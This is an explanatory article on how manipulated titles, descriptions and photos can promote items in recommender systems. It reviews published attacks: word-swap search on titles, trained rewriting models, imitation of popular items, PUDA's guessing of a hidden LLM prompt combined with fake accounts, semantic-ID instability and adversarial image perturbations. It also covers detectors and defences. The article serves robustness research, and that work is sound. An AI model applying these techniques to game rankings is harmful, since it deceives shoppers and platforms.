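# Robustness of recommender systems to manipulated item content and metadata

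## What is side information, and how does it move a recommendation?

A recommender system is software that ranks a catalogue of items separately for each user, for example to choose which products a shop shows or which videos fill a feed. Most of these systems learn from interaction data, the record of who clicked, bought, rated or watched what. Many also use side information, which is any other data about an item or a user, such as titles, descriptions, photographs, tags, soundtracks and reviews. People outside the platform supply most of it, and often they earn money when the item ranks higher. Research on robustness to manipulated content examines how much these people can gain by changing that material, and what a platform can do about it without making its recommendations worse.

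### Learning from clicks, and the item nobody has clicked

The classic way to learn from interactions is matrix factorisation. The system gives every user and every item a list of numbers, called an embedding, and all the lists have the same length. An embedding that belongs to a single user or item and comes from interactions alone is an ID vector. To estimate how well a user and an item match, the system computes the dot product of their embeddings by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high total predicts a good match.

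The numbers come from training. *VBPR* (He and McAuley, 2015) uses a common procedure called Bayesian Personalized Ranking. It takes triples of a user, an item the user bought or clicked, and an item the user did not. For each triple, it adjusts the vectors to raise the first item's score relative to the second's. The adjustment is large when the second item scores higher and close to zero when the first already scores well above it. After enough of these steps, items that the same people buy or click have similar vectors, and each user's vector points towards the kind of item that user picks.

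This breaks down for a new item, because nobody has bought it and so it never appears in a triple as the bought item. It can appear only as the item the user passed over, and training can then only push its score down. An item that arrives after the last training run has no ID vector. Researchers call such items cold, and items with enough interactions to learn from warm. The threshold varies. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2025), in *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, separate strict cold start, with no interactions, from normal cold start, with fewer than some chosen number. He and McAuley set that number at five. By that definition, cold items made up around 60% of the test set in their two Amazon clothing datasets, and 80% on Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site where most things sell only once.

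He and McAuley also measured the problem using AUC, the chance that a model scores an item the user chose above a random item the user did not choose. Random guessing gives 0.5. On Amazon women's clothing, a model using only interaction data scored 0.70 over all items but only 0.53 on cold ones. Ranking by popularity scored 0.32 on cold items. This is worse than chance, as expected, since cold items are unpopular by definition. Adding the product photo to the model raised its cold-item score to 0.68. For mobile phones and accessories, the photo raised the cold-item score less, from 0.53 to 0.61, presumably because looks matter less there.

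Those models are old, but the reason for the gain has not changed. A new item has a photo on its first day, before it has any clicks. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Multimodal Recommender Systems*, give the same reason for adding text, images, video and audio to current systems. In *LLM Reasoning for Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (2025), a language model recommends titles released after its training data ended, so it has to work from names, genres and general knowledge.

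### Who writes it

| Side information | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Title, description | Seller, creator or publisher |
| Product photo, cover, thumbnail | Seller, creator or publisher |
| Tags, hashtags, keywords | Seller or creator, on some sites also users |
| Footage and soundtrack | Creator |
| Category, genre, brand | Seller or publisher, sometimes corrected by the platform |
| Length, upload time | The platform measures these itself |
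| Reviews and comments | Customers, or whoever can open an account |
| Links in a knowledge graph (a database of entities and how they relate) | Public databases or platform staff |
| Profile, friends, language setting | The user |

Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021), in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, use the term "item providers" for the people or companies that supply items and profit when a platform recommends them. Catalogues can contain millions of items, too many for any shop to photograph itself, so Amazon lets sellers upload photos and YouTube lets creators upload thumbnails. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, coaches sellers on choosing keywords for titles and tags, though this advice is about search, not recommendations.

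TikTok publishes a partial list of the signals behind its For You feed. Much of the list is interaction data, such as which videos a person finished, liked or skipped. The list also includes the video's hashtags, soundtrack, length, and time and region of posting, along with the author's language setting. It doesn't include weights, so readers can't tell from it how much a hashtag counts compared with completed views.

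*A Survey on Knowledge Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2020) lists item attributes, reviews and users' social networks as standard kinds of side information, and *Research Commentary on Recommendations with Side Information* (2019) also covers feature hierarchies, such as a tree of product categories. Some kinds are easier to falsify than others. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides a short video into its packaging (the cover, title and hashtags) and its body (the footage). A creator can put a new caption on the cover with almost no effort, but replacing the footage requires filming again.

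### From a title to a score

A recommender cannot multiply a title by a user vector, so it first uses an encoder to turn the title into numbers. An encoder is a neural network already trained on a large general collection of text or pictures. Sentence-BERT, a popular text encoder, splits a title into word pieces, gives each piece a vector, adjusts those vectors based on the surrounding pieces, and averages them into one vector. For product photos, He and McAuley used a network trained to label 1.2 million pictures and kept the 4,096 numbers that a late layer produced for each photo.

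Those 4,096 numbers describe pictures in general and contain little information about taste. The recommender therefore multiplies them by a matrix, learned from clicks, that reduces them to perhaps twenty numbers. The encoder itself doesn't change. Some systems, such as the one described in *When Text-as-Vision Meets Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026), also rescale the result to length one. The output is the item's content embedding, z. The system also learns a matching content vector, p, for each user from the content of items that user chose before.

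The score then has two parts:

**s(u,i) = (user ID vector · item ID vector) + (user content vector p · item content embedding z)**

This is the core of He and McAuley's formula, which also has a constant and some bias terms. One bias term depends on the photo and is the same for every user, so a photo can raise an item's score a little for everyone. Most multimodal recommenders combine ID vectors and content features in a similar way, according to *Learning Item Representations Directly from Multimodal Features for Effective Recommendation* (2025), and several join the two lists end to end. The dot product of the joined lists equals the sum above.

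In *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?*, Pomo, Attimonelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether the second part helps only because it makes the model bigger. They replaced the content features with random noise on three Amazon product categories and concluded that how informative the features are matters more than the number of parameters. A change in z should therefore show up in the ranking.

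Suppose a user has p = (1.0, 0.5) and a new item has z = (0.2, 0.1). The item is cold and has no ID term, so its whole score is the content part, 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The seller then edits the title, which adds (0.3, 0.2) to z. The embedding becomes (0.5, 0.3) and the score rises to 0.65. If the last item on the user's top-K list, the K items the user sees, scores 0.60, the new item enters the list.

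Suppose a warm item has the same embedding and receives the same edit. Many people have seen this item, and users similar to this one tended to pass it by, so its ID term is -0.30. The edit again adds 0.40, but this only raises the score from -0.05 to 0.35, so the item stays off the list. The record of people not wanting the item protected the list. Being warm would not have been enough by itself, because with these numbers the edit would also have pushed any warm item with an ID term between -0.05 and 0.35 over the threshold.

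There is a general limit on what an edit can do here. If the edit changes z by Δz, the score changes by p · Δz, and a dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality):

**|change in score| ≤ length of p × length of Δz**

In the example, p has length 1.118 and Δz has length 0.361, so an edit of that length could gain at most 0.403. The seller gained 0.40, nearly the maximum, because the edit pointed in almost the same direction as the user's vector p. An edit of the same length at right angles to p would have gained nothing.

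Every user sees the same title, but users have different vectors, so the edit affects their scores differently. It raises the score by 0.05 for a user with p = (-0.5, 1.0) and lowers it by 0.26 for a user with p = (-1.0, 0.2). The average change in score across all users is the dot product of the average user vector and Δz. A seller who wants to reach the whole audience therefore needs to move z in the direction that most users share, while a seller targeting a particular group can use that group's average vector.

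The limit offers less protection than it appears to, because it depends on the length of Δz, and people edit titles and photos rather than z itself. The encoder determines how far z moves, so a three-word change can move it much further than a thirty-word change. Rescaling z to length one does not help much, because two vectors of length one can still be a distance of 2 apart. For the user above, that allows a change of up to 2.24, compared with a threshold of 0.60. In experiments, edited text and images do move z far enough to raise items in the rankings.

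The limit also depends on the score being a dot product. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, distinguish recommenders in which a language model only supplies embeddings from those in which it reads a written description of the user and the candidates and produces the recommendations itself. The formula fits many systems of the first kind. Systems of the second kind have no p or z to multiply, so no such limit follows.

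### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

The older way to manipulate a recommender is fake-user injection, also called shilling, which leaves titles and photos unchanged. The attacker creates fake accounts and has them click or rate the target item along with other, carefully chosen items. In the next training run, the target's ID vector moves towards the real users whom the fake ones resemble. Fake users mainly affect the first part of the score in the formula, while edited content mainly affects the second.

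The two also tend to differ in timing. A poisoning attack changes the data a model trains on. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train the recommender on the genuine and malicious data together, and the outer problem is to adjust the malicious data until the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers seldom have the real system, so they usually run the inner step on a surrogate model built to resemble it.

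An evasion attack, such as the worked example above, changes the item but not the trained model. When the system encodes the item again, z changes, and so does the score. This is hardly possible with collaborative filtering, which recommends from interaction data alone. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Recommender System* that such systems cannot score a new item until somebody updates the model, so they restrict their survey to attacks during training. With an encoder, the system can score new or changed items without a model update, whether the seller is honest or not.

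A single edit can work as evasion until the next training run and as poisoning once it enters the training data. If the higher rank has meanwhile brought in clicks from real people, the model also trains on those clicks, and the item's ID term should rise too.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For recommenders, the usual goal is promotion, which means getting a chosen item onto more recommendation lists. An attacker may also want to push a rival's item down or make the whole service worse, a goal that Wang, Yu and colleagues associate with competing platforms. Cohen and colleagues also distinguish attacks that target one specific user, a segment with similar tastes, or everybody. Targeting everybody requires no knowledge of individuals but also shows the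 item to people who would never buy it.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the model's parameters and can calculate which change to the input raises the score fastest, to black-box, where they can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Recommenders with content features often fall in between, because the encoder is publicly available even when the rest of the model is secret. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, define three attackers. The first is an insider with access to the user embeddings, a case they consider unrealistic but useful as an upper bound. The second has only the encoder and knows of a product that sells well. The third and weakest has only knowledge of the market.

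Even black-box experiments can give the attacker more access than a real one would have. Wang, Cao and colleagues let their simulated creator check sample users' scores up to 200 times per video, which they concede real creators can rarely do.

The attackers' abilities also differ. An attacker with fake users needs accounts, and more of them work better, but a seller who edits a listing needs only the listing. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, the creator can change the packaging of one upload but cannot add interactions, control other accounts or alter the model. The edit also has to make sense to buyers, since a nonsensical title will not sell much even if it ranks first. Liu and Larson argue that the moment of upload matters most, because a platform could forbid changes to an image once its item begins to collect interactions. That rule would not stop images manipulated from the start.

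### Measuring exposure and quality

The most direct measure of a promotion attack is exposure, the share of users whose top K recommendations contain the promoted item. Papers call it Hit@K, ER@K, HR@N or reach, and choose K anywhere from 5 to 500. Small increases can matter. Liu and Larson calculate that a rise of 0.01 in HR@5 on their Amazon menswear data, which has about 34,000 users, puts an item in front of about 340 more people. The term "hit rate" can be confusing because many papers on recommendation quality use it for how often the list contains the item a user actually chose.

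Two other measures track changes in an item's score or rank, regardless of whether it reaches the recommendation list. Prediction shift is the average change in an item's score. Rank gain, which Wang, Cao and colleagues use, is the average number of places an item climbs, as a percentage of the catalogue. A small prediction shift can hide a gain in exposure. If each of the three users from the example has a threshold of 0.60, the edit changes the cold item's score by +0.40, +0.05 and -0.26, an average of 0.06, yet exposure goes from none of the three users to one. Conversely, a large rank gain can leave exposure unchanged. An item that climbs from rank 80,000 to rank 50,000 in a 100,000-item catalogue gains 30 percentage points but is still too far down for any user to see it.

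Quality means how well the system still recommends what people want. To measure it, researchers hide some of each user's real choices, have the system rank the catalogue, and look for the hidden items. Recall@K is the share of hidden items that appear in the top K. NDCG@10 also gives more credit to items ranked higher. With one hidden item per user, a list scores 1 if the item comes first, 0.5 if it comes third, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it is not in the top ten. The reported figure is the average over users.

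These figures are usually low because the catalogue is large and the target is small. The undefended system in *Beyond Covers and Titles* has an NDCG@10 of 0.0475, about what a system would get by ranking perfectly for one user in 21 and failing completely for the rest. Its Recall@100 on cold videos is 0.113. A defence that lowers NDCG@10 by 0.005 therefore removes about a tenth of the system's score, so relative changes are more useful to compare than absolute ones.

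## How do rewritten titles and descriptions raise an item?

An edit to a listing raises the item when it moves the item's content embedding towards the vectors of many users, but it is hard to predict from the words alone which way the embedding will move. Published attacks therefore either change the text by trial and error, checking how the recommender responds, or start from the text of items that already rank highly.

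Most recommenders in these experiments were trained on interaction data to score or predict items from their text. That makes them a different kind of target from a general-purpose language model that ranks a list of products on request.

### Trial and error on a title

*Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks four recommenders built on language models. The main target is RecFormer, which has no ID vectors. It represents an item as a sentence and a user as the sequence of sentences for the items they chose, then ranks the whole catalogue by how well each item matches the user. The other three, P5, TALLRec and CoLLM, put titles into a written question and estimate how likely the user is to want the item.

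The attacker could change the target item's title and nothing else, and only after training had ended. If f(u, t′) is the score for user u when the item has the new title t′, the goal is:

**find the t′ that maximises the average of f(u, t′) over users**

The search method comes from research on fooling text classifiers. It goes roughly like this:

1. Propose a small change to the title, such as a synonym for one word, a typo or an extra punctuation mark.
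2. Reject the change if it breaks a constraint, for example if the new title is too far from the old one in meaning.
3. Send the new title to the recommender and record the item's score.
4. Keep the change if the score went up, and return to step 1. Stop when the score is high enough or there is nothing left to try.

Some attacks first find the words that affect an item's score most, then use their queries to test changes to those words. The attacker does not need the model's parameters but does need a score for every query, and shoppers see recommendations without scores.

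Zhang and colleagues ran four versions of this loop. For comparison, they also added praise words to titles and had GPT-3.5 make titles more attractive, both without any feedback from the recommender. The data came from Amazon's beauty, toys and sports categories, with a random tenth of the items as targets. Exposure here covers the top 50 places. The last column of the table shows exposure after a defence in which GPT-3.5 corrects the titles. These are the results for RecFormer on beauty products:

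| Change to the title | Queries per title | Exposure | Exposure after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.46% | – |
| Praise words added | 0 | 0.39% | – |
| GPT-3.5 rewrite | 0 | 0.58% | – |
| Punctuation inserted (PuncAttack) | 73 | 1.65% | 0.60% |
| Typos (DeepWordBug) | 47 | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Words that fit the context (BertAttack) | 209 | 2.71% | 2.04% |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 104 | 2.84% | 2.01% |

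TextFooler changed about 3.7 words per title and raised exposure, the share of users whose lists include the item, from 0.00458 to 0.02844, a gain of 520%. The targets were a random tenth of the catalogue, so the starting figure is about what an ordinary item gets. In a shop with a million users, the edit would take an item from about 4,600 lists to about 28,400, which is still under 3% of users. Popular items gained more, with exposure rising by 0.024 for the 150 most popular items and by 0.015 for the 150 least popular.

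Praise words, probably a naive seller's first attempt, lost 15% on beauty products and 14% on sports products, and made no difference on toys. Presumably, they move an item's embedding towards praise in general rather than towards the titles in people's purchase histories. The GPT rewrite gained 27% on beauty products, 25% on toys and only 4% on sports products.

The edits seem less subtle than Zhang and colleagues say. TextFooler's beauty titles scored 0.64 for word overlap with the originals, where 1 means identical. Their perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text is to a language model, rose from 612 to 961. The GPT rewrites changed more of the words but had a lower perplexity than the originals.

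The same study compared edited titles with four kinds of fake-user injection. Exposure in this test was 0.00449 without an attack, between 0.00402 and 0.00430 with fake users, and 0.01886 with titles edited by TextFooler. The recommender was evidently a RecFormer fine-tuned on the shop's own data, since its NDCG@10 was 0.031, against 0.013 in the first test. Fine-tuned models also resisted the edits better. Fake users probably achieved little because RecFormer has no ID vectors for them to move, so this result is weak evidence about recommenders that have them.

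Zhang and colleagues also argue that fake users damage the whole service while edited titles barely affect it, but their figures for beauty products show little difference. TextFooler's edits to a tenth of the catalogue lowered NDCG@10 by 4.6%, and the four fake-user attacks lowered it by 0.7% to 5.0%.

A seller who cannot query the platform might search for an effective title on another model and reuse it. Reusing titles worked only between recommenders with the same underlying language model. TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA, and titles tuned on CoLLM raised TALLRec's average predicted chance of a purchase on beauty products from 0.159 to 0.211. On RecFormer, which uses a different language model, the same titles cut exposure from 0.00144 to 0.00064, so an attacker who guesses the wrong language model can demote their own product.

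The correction defence removed 92% of the gain from typos on beauty products but only 35% of the gain from synonyms. On sports products it removed 3% of TextFooler's gain. This is expected, because swapping in a synonym usually leaves no error to correct. Recommendation quality hardly changed.

### Training a model to write for the ranking

Word swaps leave most of a text as it was. Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, rewrote whole product descriptions and trained a language model to do it. In the first phase, the model trains on all the descriptions in the catalogue, which a seller could collect from the website. This teaches it how such texts usually read. The second phase adds a rank-promotion loss:

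**loss = text loss + λ × sum over users u and targets i of max(best score for u − score of i for u + 0.01, 0)**

The best score is the highest score the recommender predicts for that user on any item. If it is 4.80 and the target scores 4.10, the user-target pair adds 0.71 to the loss. Once the target exceeds the old best score by 0.01, the pair adds nothing, so training concentrates on users for whom the item still ranks low. Maximising the scores directly would keep raising the item's score even for users who already have it in first place. The text loss keeps the output readable, and λ sets the balance between the two losses.

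Training on this loss requires the recommender's gradients, which measure how the score changes with small changes in the text embedding. A white-box attacker takes them from the recommender itself, while a black-box attacker trains a surrogate to reproduce the recommender's predicted scores and uses the surrogate's gradients.

The four recommenders in this study combine text with interaction data. The researchers removed items with few interactions, so all the targets were warm. The table shows results on Amazon books with 1% of items as targets. Lower rank numbers are better for the attacker.

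| Recommender | Average rank, original text | White-box rewrite | Black-box rewrite | Share of all top-20 places held by targets, original → white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 | 10.9% → 55.9% |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 | 8.8% → 18.0% |
| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 | 9.1% → 9.0% |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 | 9.7% → 13.0% |

The last column is not comparable with the exposure figures from Zhang and colleagues. A random 1% of the items would normally hold about 1% of the places, but here they held around 10% before any attack, which suggests that each ranking covered a fairly small pool of candidates.

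Some recommenders resisted the rewrites better than others. FDSA relies heavily on its item ID vectors, and the rewrites hardly changed its rankings. The record of past clicks protected the warm item in the same way in the earlier worked example. AMR also resisted, which Oh and colleagues attribute to its training on deliberately disturbed text features.

Nearly all of the gain came from the rank-promotion loss. On HybridMF, the first phase alone left the average rank slightly worse than the original, at 550.5. The second phase alone brought it to 398.0, and both together to 366.0. When GPT-4 rewrote descriptions without any ranking information, the average rank worsened on HybridMF (579.4) but improved somewhat on UniSRec (522.8). A variant that needs fewer resources gives a large language model a few of the trained model's rewrites as examples. It reached 433.0 on UniSRec, better than the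 full black-box method, but only 536.1 on HybridMF.

Five people chose the most realistic of three texts for each of 100 products in total. They picked the original description 59 times, the trained model's rewrite 32 times and a GPT-2 text 9 times, so the rewrites often passed for genuine. Some rewrites also contained invented facts about the product. Oh and colleagues think this matters little to an attacker, although a buyer who notices may well return the product.

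### Imitating popular items

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, studied recommenders that, like RecFormer, represent items by their text alone. They first tested older attacks and got almost the opposite result from Zhang and colleagues. TextFooler barely worked, with an exposure of 0.0012 on RecFormer for beauty products. Fake users raised exposure only when they made up more than 0.1% of all accounts, which Wang and colleagues consider too expensive for a real attacker.

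The studies probably disagree about TextFooler because synonyms seem to help only when the attacker can check which ones work. Another method in the same comparison, TextRecAttack, changes words one after another and keeps the versions that do best in the recommender. It reached 0.0294, close to the 0.0284 that Zhang and colleagues reported for TextFooler. The disagreement about fake users is harder to settle because the two studies tested them on different models and chose their target items differently.

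Wang and colleagues then built their own attack, TextSimu, because sellers control their listings and can change more than a few words. It finds the popular item whose text is closest to the target item's and uses it as a reference. It also extracts about 20 keywords from the 50 closest popular items. Five language-model agents with different invented personalities each rewrite the target's text to resemble the reference and include the keywords, and a summary step merges their versions. The agents then revise the result over several rounds, using feedback on how often the recommender shows the item.

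Popular items tend to have embeddings in the direction that many users' vectors share. Rewriting a target item's text to resemble theirs moves its embedding in the same direction, which tends to raise its score for those users. The targets came from the less popular 90% of items. On beauty products, their exposure after the rewrite was 2.8% on MoRec, 3.2% on ZESRec, 5.1% on UniSRec and 7.4% on RecFormer. Copying the text of a random other item gave only 0.6% exposure on RecFormer, so resembling popular items matters.

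On RecFormer, exposure was lower for office products, at 1.25%, but this is still about fifty times the average. That catalogue has 202,514 items, so with 50 places per user, an average item reaches about 0.025% of users. Adding fake users to TextSimu raised exposure on RecFormer for beauty products from 7.4% to about 10%. In all these tests the training data included the rewritten text, so these were poisoning attacks, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested evasion.

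Wang and colleagues also propose a detector. It splits an item's text in two and has a language model write the second part several times from the first. If the real second part closely matches the generated ones, a machine probably wrote it. The detector also checks whether the real and generated versions lead to very different numbers of recommendations. On beauty products, 95% of the items it flagged were manipulated, and it flagged 93% of the manipulated items, but all the manipulated text in that test came from TextSimu. Honest sellers also use language models to write listings, and the text comparison would count against them.

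Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) tested small rewrites in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*. They told a language model to change at most 10% of the tokens (words or word pieces) in film descriptions while keeping the meaning close to the original. The edits added emotional words, borrowed phrases from five popular films, or did both. Their recommender first retrieves 50 films by comparing descriptions with a user profile, and then a language model picks the final list.

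The results of Nazary and colleagues are mixed, although they conclude that such small edits reliably shift rankings. When the system used OpenAI's models, the edits improved the average rank of unpopular films in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 7.0 to 4.7 in one of the final lists. When it used Sentence Transformer, an openly available text encoder, they improved it in one of nine. With this encoder, the edited films fell at the retrieval stage from an average rank of 21 to between 29 and 33. The single improvement was to an average rank of exactly 1.00, which suggests that very few of the edited films made it onto the list.

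Attempts to push popular films down raised them in 16 of 18 comparisons and lowered them by less than a fifth of a place in the other two. As with the titles that failed to transfer between models, the outcome depends heavily on the encoder, and a seller usually doesn't know which one the platform uses.

### When the prompt and the model are both hidden

Many newer recommenders send a language model the user's history along with a prompt, a written instruction that the platform keeps secret. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PUDA, an attack designed for this situation. The attack targets SPRec, which converts the history to text and uses a fine-tuned language model to generate the next item. The attacker can see 20% of the interactions, since some are public as reviews. They can also request a limited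 number of recommendation lists, edit the promoted item's title and open fake accounts.

PUDA starts by guessing the platform's prompt. A language model receives example user histories and the item that followed each one, and proposes several instructions that could lead to those items. Each instruction's score is how often a surrogate recommender using it predicts the right item. The best instruction carries over unchanged to the next round, and new candidates come from merging the two best and rewording some of the other good ones. The search ends when the top score stops improving. The final instruction doesn't have to match the platform's wording, as long as it leads to similar recommendations.

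The surrogate is a language model with about one billion parameters, compared with three billion for the victim. To get more training data from the 20% of interactions, the attacker swaps or removes some of the items in real histories. They then query the victim once with each altered history and train the surrogate on the recommendations it returns. After that, the attacker can query the surrogate as often as they like without contacting the platform.

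To rewrite the title, the attacker next collects titles of popular items, and of items that the surrogate recommends often although few people have bought them. A language model identifies the structure and tone these titles share, and rewrites the target's title to match while keeping its core name. An automatic check accepts the new title if it is close enough in meaning to the old one and shares enough words with it. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the new title of an eyebrow pencil adds its size and a claim about how long it lasts. The check does not test whether such additions are true.

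Finally, the attacker creates fake accounts equal in number to 2% of all users, each with as many interactions as a normal user. Every fake history begins with a popular item. For each later position, the attacker considers candidates from the surrogate's recommendations, the targets and the most popular items, and picks the one that keeps the history closest to an average real one. When the platform retrains, its model learns from these histories to associate the targets with popular items.

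Zhao and colleagues promoted five of the least popular items in each of three datasets. The hit rate in the top 50 rose from 0.0317% to 0.0927% on beauty products, from 0.0843% to 0.1635% on Steam (a shop for computer games), and from zero to 0.0657% on Goodreads (a site for book reviews). On Goodreads, inserting punctuation achieved the same rate without any fake accounts, and no attack got a target into a top ten.

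These hit rates are very small. The beauty dataset has 40,226 users, so if the hit rate is the share of users reached, the attack raised the targets' reach from about 13 users to about 37. The 2% budget means about 800 fake accounts. With 54,542 products and 50 places per user, an average product reaches 0.092% of users, so PUDA lifted very obscure items to roughly average exposure. The same calculation gives 0.156% for Steam, which is also close to the hit rate after the attack.

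The evidence for how much each part contributes is strongest for the fake histories. Zhao and colleagues combined titles from TextFooler and DeepWordBug with three kinds of fake history: random ones, ones full of popular items, and their own surrogate-guided ones. The surrogate-guided histories worked best on all three datasets. Random histories were unreliable. They raised the hit rate for DeepWordBug titles on beauty products from 0.0318% to 0.0450%, but lowered it for PuncAttack titles on Goodreads from 0.0657% to 0.0552%.

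A better guess at the prompt also made the attack more effective. Surrogates trained with PUDA's prompt agreed with the victim more often than surrogates trained with prompts from two other search methods, and fake histories built with the PUDA surrogates promoted the targets better.

How much the rewritten title contributes is less clear. Exposure grew steadily as the share of fake accounts rose from 0.5% to 2%. Zhao and colleagues say only that exposure stayed above zero in the runs with no fake accounts, but on beauty products and Steam it was already above zero before anyone edited a title. In the same study, TextFooler's rewritten titles, used without fake histories, halved the hit rate on beauty products, to 0.0159%.

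This weakens a common argument for worrying about text attacks in particular. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), for example, describes them as needing very few resources and large-scale fake-user injection as infeasible. Here, against a fine-tuned model and with very unpopular items, rewriting the text seems to have achieved little without fake users.

### Codes computed from text

SPRec generates text, but many newer generative recommenders output a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes computed from the item's content. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also used semantic IDs as inputs to more conventional ranking models, where they help with items that have little interaction history.

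One common way to compute the codes uses several codebooks, which are numbered lists of reference vectors. An encoder turns the item's text into an embedding, and the system finds the nearest vector in the first codebook. That vector's number is the first code. The system then subtracts the vector from the embedding, finds the vector nearest the remainder in the second codebook, and so on for perhaps three or four codes. Items with the same first code are broadly similar, and the later codes separate them more finely.

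To recommend an item, the model predicts its first code, then its second, and so on. At each step it keeps a fixed number of the most likely code sequences so far and drops the others, along with every item under them. The earlier limit on what an edit can gain does not apply here, because the score is not a dot product. A tiny change to an item's embedding can matter a lot if it crosses the boundary between two codes. For example, if the embedding were a single number and the first codebook contained 0 and 10, an item at 4.9 would get the code for 0 and an item at 5.1 the code for 10, which would put them on different branches from then on.

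In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often rearranging an item's description changes its code. They reordered the description fields of items from three Amazon categories, for instance by moving the title ahead of the descriptive text, without changing any words. The original and rearranged embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, and searching the catalogue with the rearranged text returned the right item first more than 99% of the time. Even so, an average of 38.4% of items received a different complete code across eight ways of building the codes, with a range of 14.0% to 73.5% depending on the method and category. A real rewrite also changes the words, so it would probably change more codes.

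They also tested what happens to such items if nobody retrains the recommender. With a system called TIGER on office products, 18.1% of the items that users actually chose next remained candidates after the first code, 0.04% after the second and none after the third. Wang, Li and colleagues propose using a second, ordinary ranking to keep promising partial code sequences from being discarded. This carried 13% to 14% of the items through the third code, but the model still couldn't retrieve any of them because it had not learned the extra code that distinguishes items whose other codes are identical. So if a platform recomputes codes after every edit without retraining, an innocent change to a listing could make an established product disappear from recommendations. *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) argues for treating a semantic ID as a contract between the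 parts of the system that produce the codes, generate them and serve the results, an idea that fits this failure well.

A seller could in principle exploit the same instability by trying different wordings until the item gets the same first codes as popular products. Reordering words is sometimes enough to change the code, so the edits might be very hard to spot. But the seller would need to see the codes or have a good surrogate, and the results of Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that a random change is much more likely to hurt than to help. No published attack appears to have tried this. The closest is *AlignPoison* (2026), which attacks semantic-ID recommenders by injecting fake interaction histories and does not change the item text or the method of computing codes.

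## How do altered images raise an item?

An altered photo raises an item in the same way as an altered title, by moving the item's embedding towards the vectors of many users, but it gives an attacker much finer control. A title has perhaps a dozen words, and readers can see a changed word, whereas a photo has many thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them slightly without most shoppers noticing.

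### From pixels to a score

In VBPR, He and McAuley's recommender, every step from the photo to the score is smooth, so a tiny change in one pixel value causes a tiny change in the score. An attacker who has the whole model can work backwards through it and calculate the gradient for every pixel value. For small changes:

**change in score ≈ sum over all pixel values of (gradient × change in that value)**

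If no value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The gain is then ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values.

A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose changing one value by one level changes the score by a millionth on average. Moving every value four levels in whichever direction raises the score then adds about 0.60, the amount needed to enter the list in the earlier worked example. Moving the values up or down at random would typically change the score by less than 0.002, because the effects would mostly cancel. This estimate assumes the score changes linearly, which is only approximately true of real networks, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradients after each.

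### Three attacks on photos of new products

Liu and Larson attacked three kinds of recommender. AlexRank ranks items by how closely their photos resemble those of items the user already chose, without learning from other shoppers' clicks. VBPR combines photos with ID vectors. DVBPR trains the image network together with the recommender and scores items from their photos alone.

The data came from Amazon menswear and Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site. From each dataset, the researchers picked 1,000 "cold" items, which no user had interacted with, and left them out of training. A model trained only on interactions then shortlisted 1,000 items for each user. The researchers added one item that the user had chosen and one cold item, with either its original or its altered photo, and the visual recommender ranked all 1,002.

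They designed an attack for each of their three levels of knowledge:

- The insider attack (INSA) uses the platform's user embeddings. It changes the pixels to raise the predicted preference summed over all users.
- The expert attack (EXPA) uses only the image network and the photo of a popular "hook" item. It changes the pixels until the network's features for the photo are close to its features for the hook. The hooks were a pair of Levi's jeans on Amazon and a grey coat on Tradesy.
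- The semantic attack (SEMA) needs no model. The tested version pastes a small picture of the hook item beside the product, with a caption suggesting that the two go together. A seller could do this more naturally by photographing a model wearing both, but the researchers did not make 1,000 such photos.

The table shows the average share of users who had the cold item in their top five. Liu and Larson tested AMR, a version of VBPR with adversarial training, as a defence.

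| Recommender | Shop | Original photo | Insider | Expert | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank | Amazon | 0.11% | 82.96% | 0.36% | 0.17% |
| VBPR | Amazon | 0.17% | 26.78% | 1.50% | 0.27% |
| DVBPR | Amazon | 0.10% | 72.11% | 6.46% | 1.81% |
| AMR | Amazon | 0.13% | 74.76% | 1.85% | 0.07% |
| AlexRank | Tradesy | 0.03% | 93.99% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| VBPR | Tradesy | 0.22% | 7.83% | 0.48% | 0.48% |
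| DVBPR | Tradesy | 0.11% | 27.11% | 3.84% | 0.05% |
| AMR | Tradesy | 0.13% | 28.58% | 0.39% | 0.47% |

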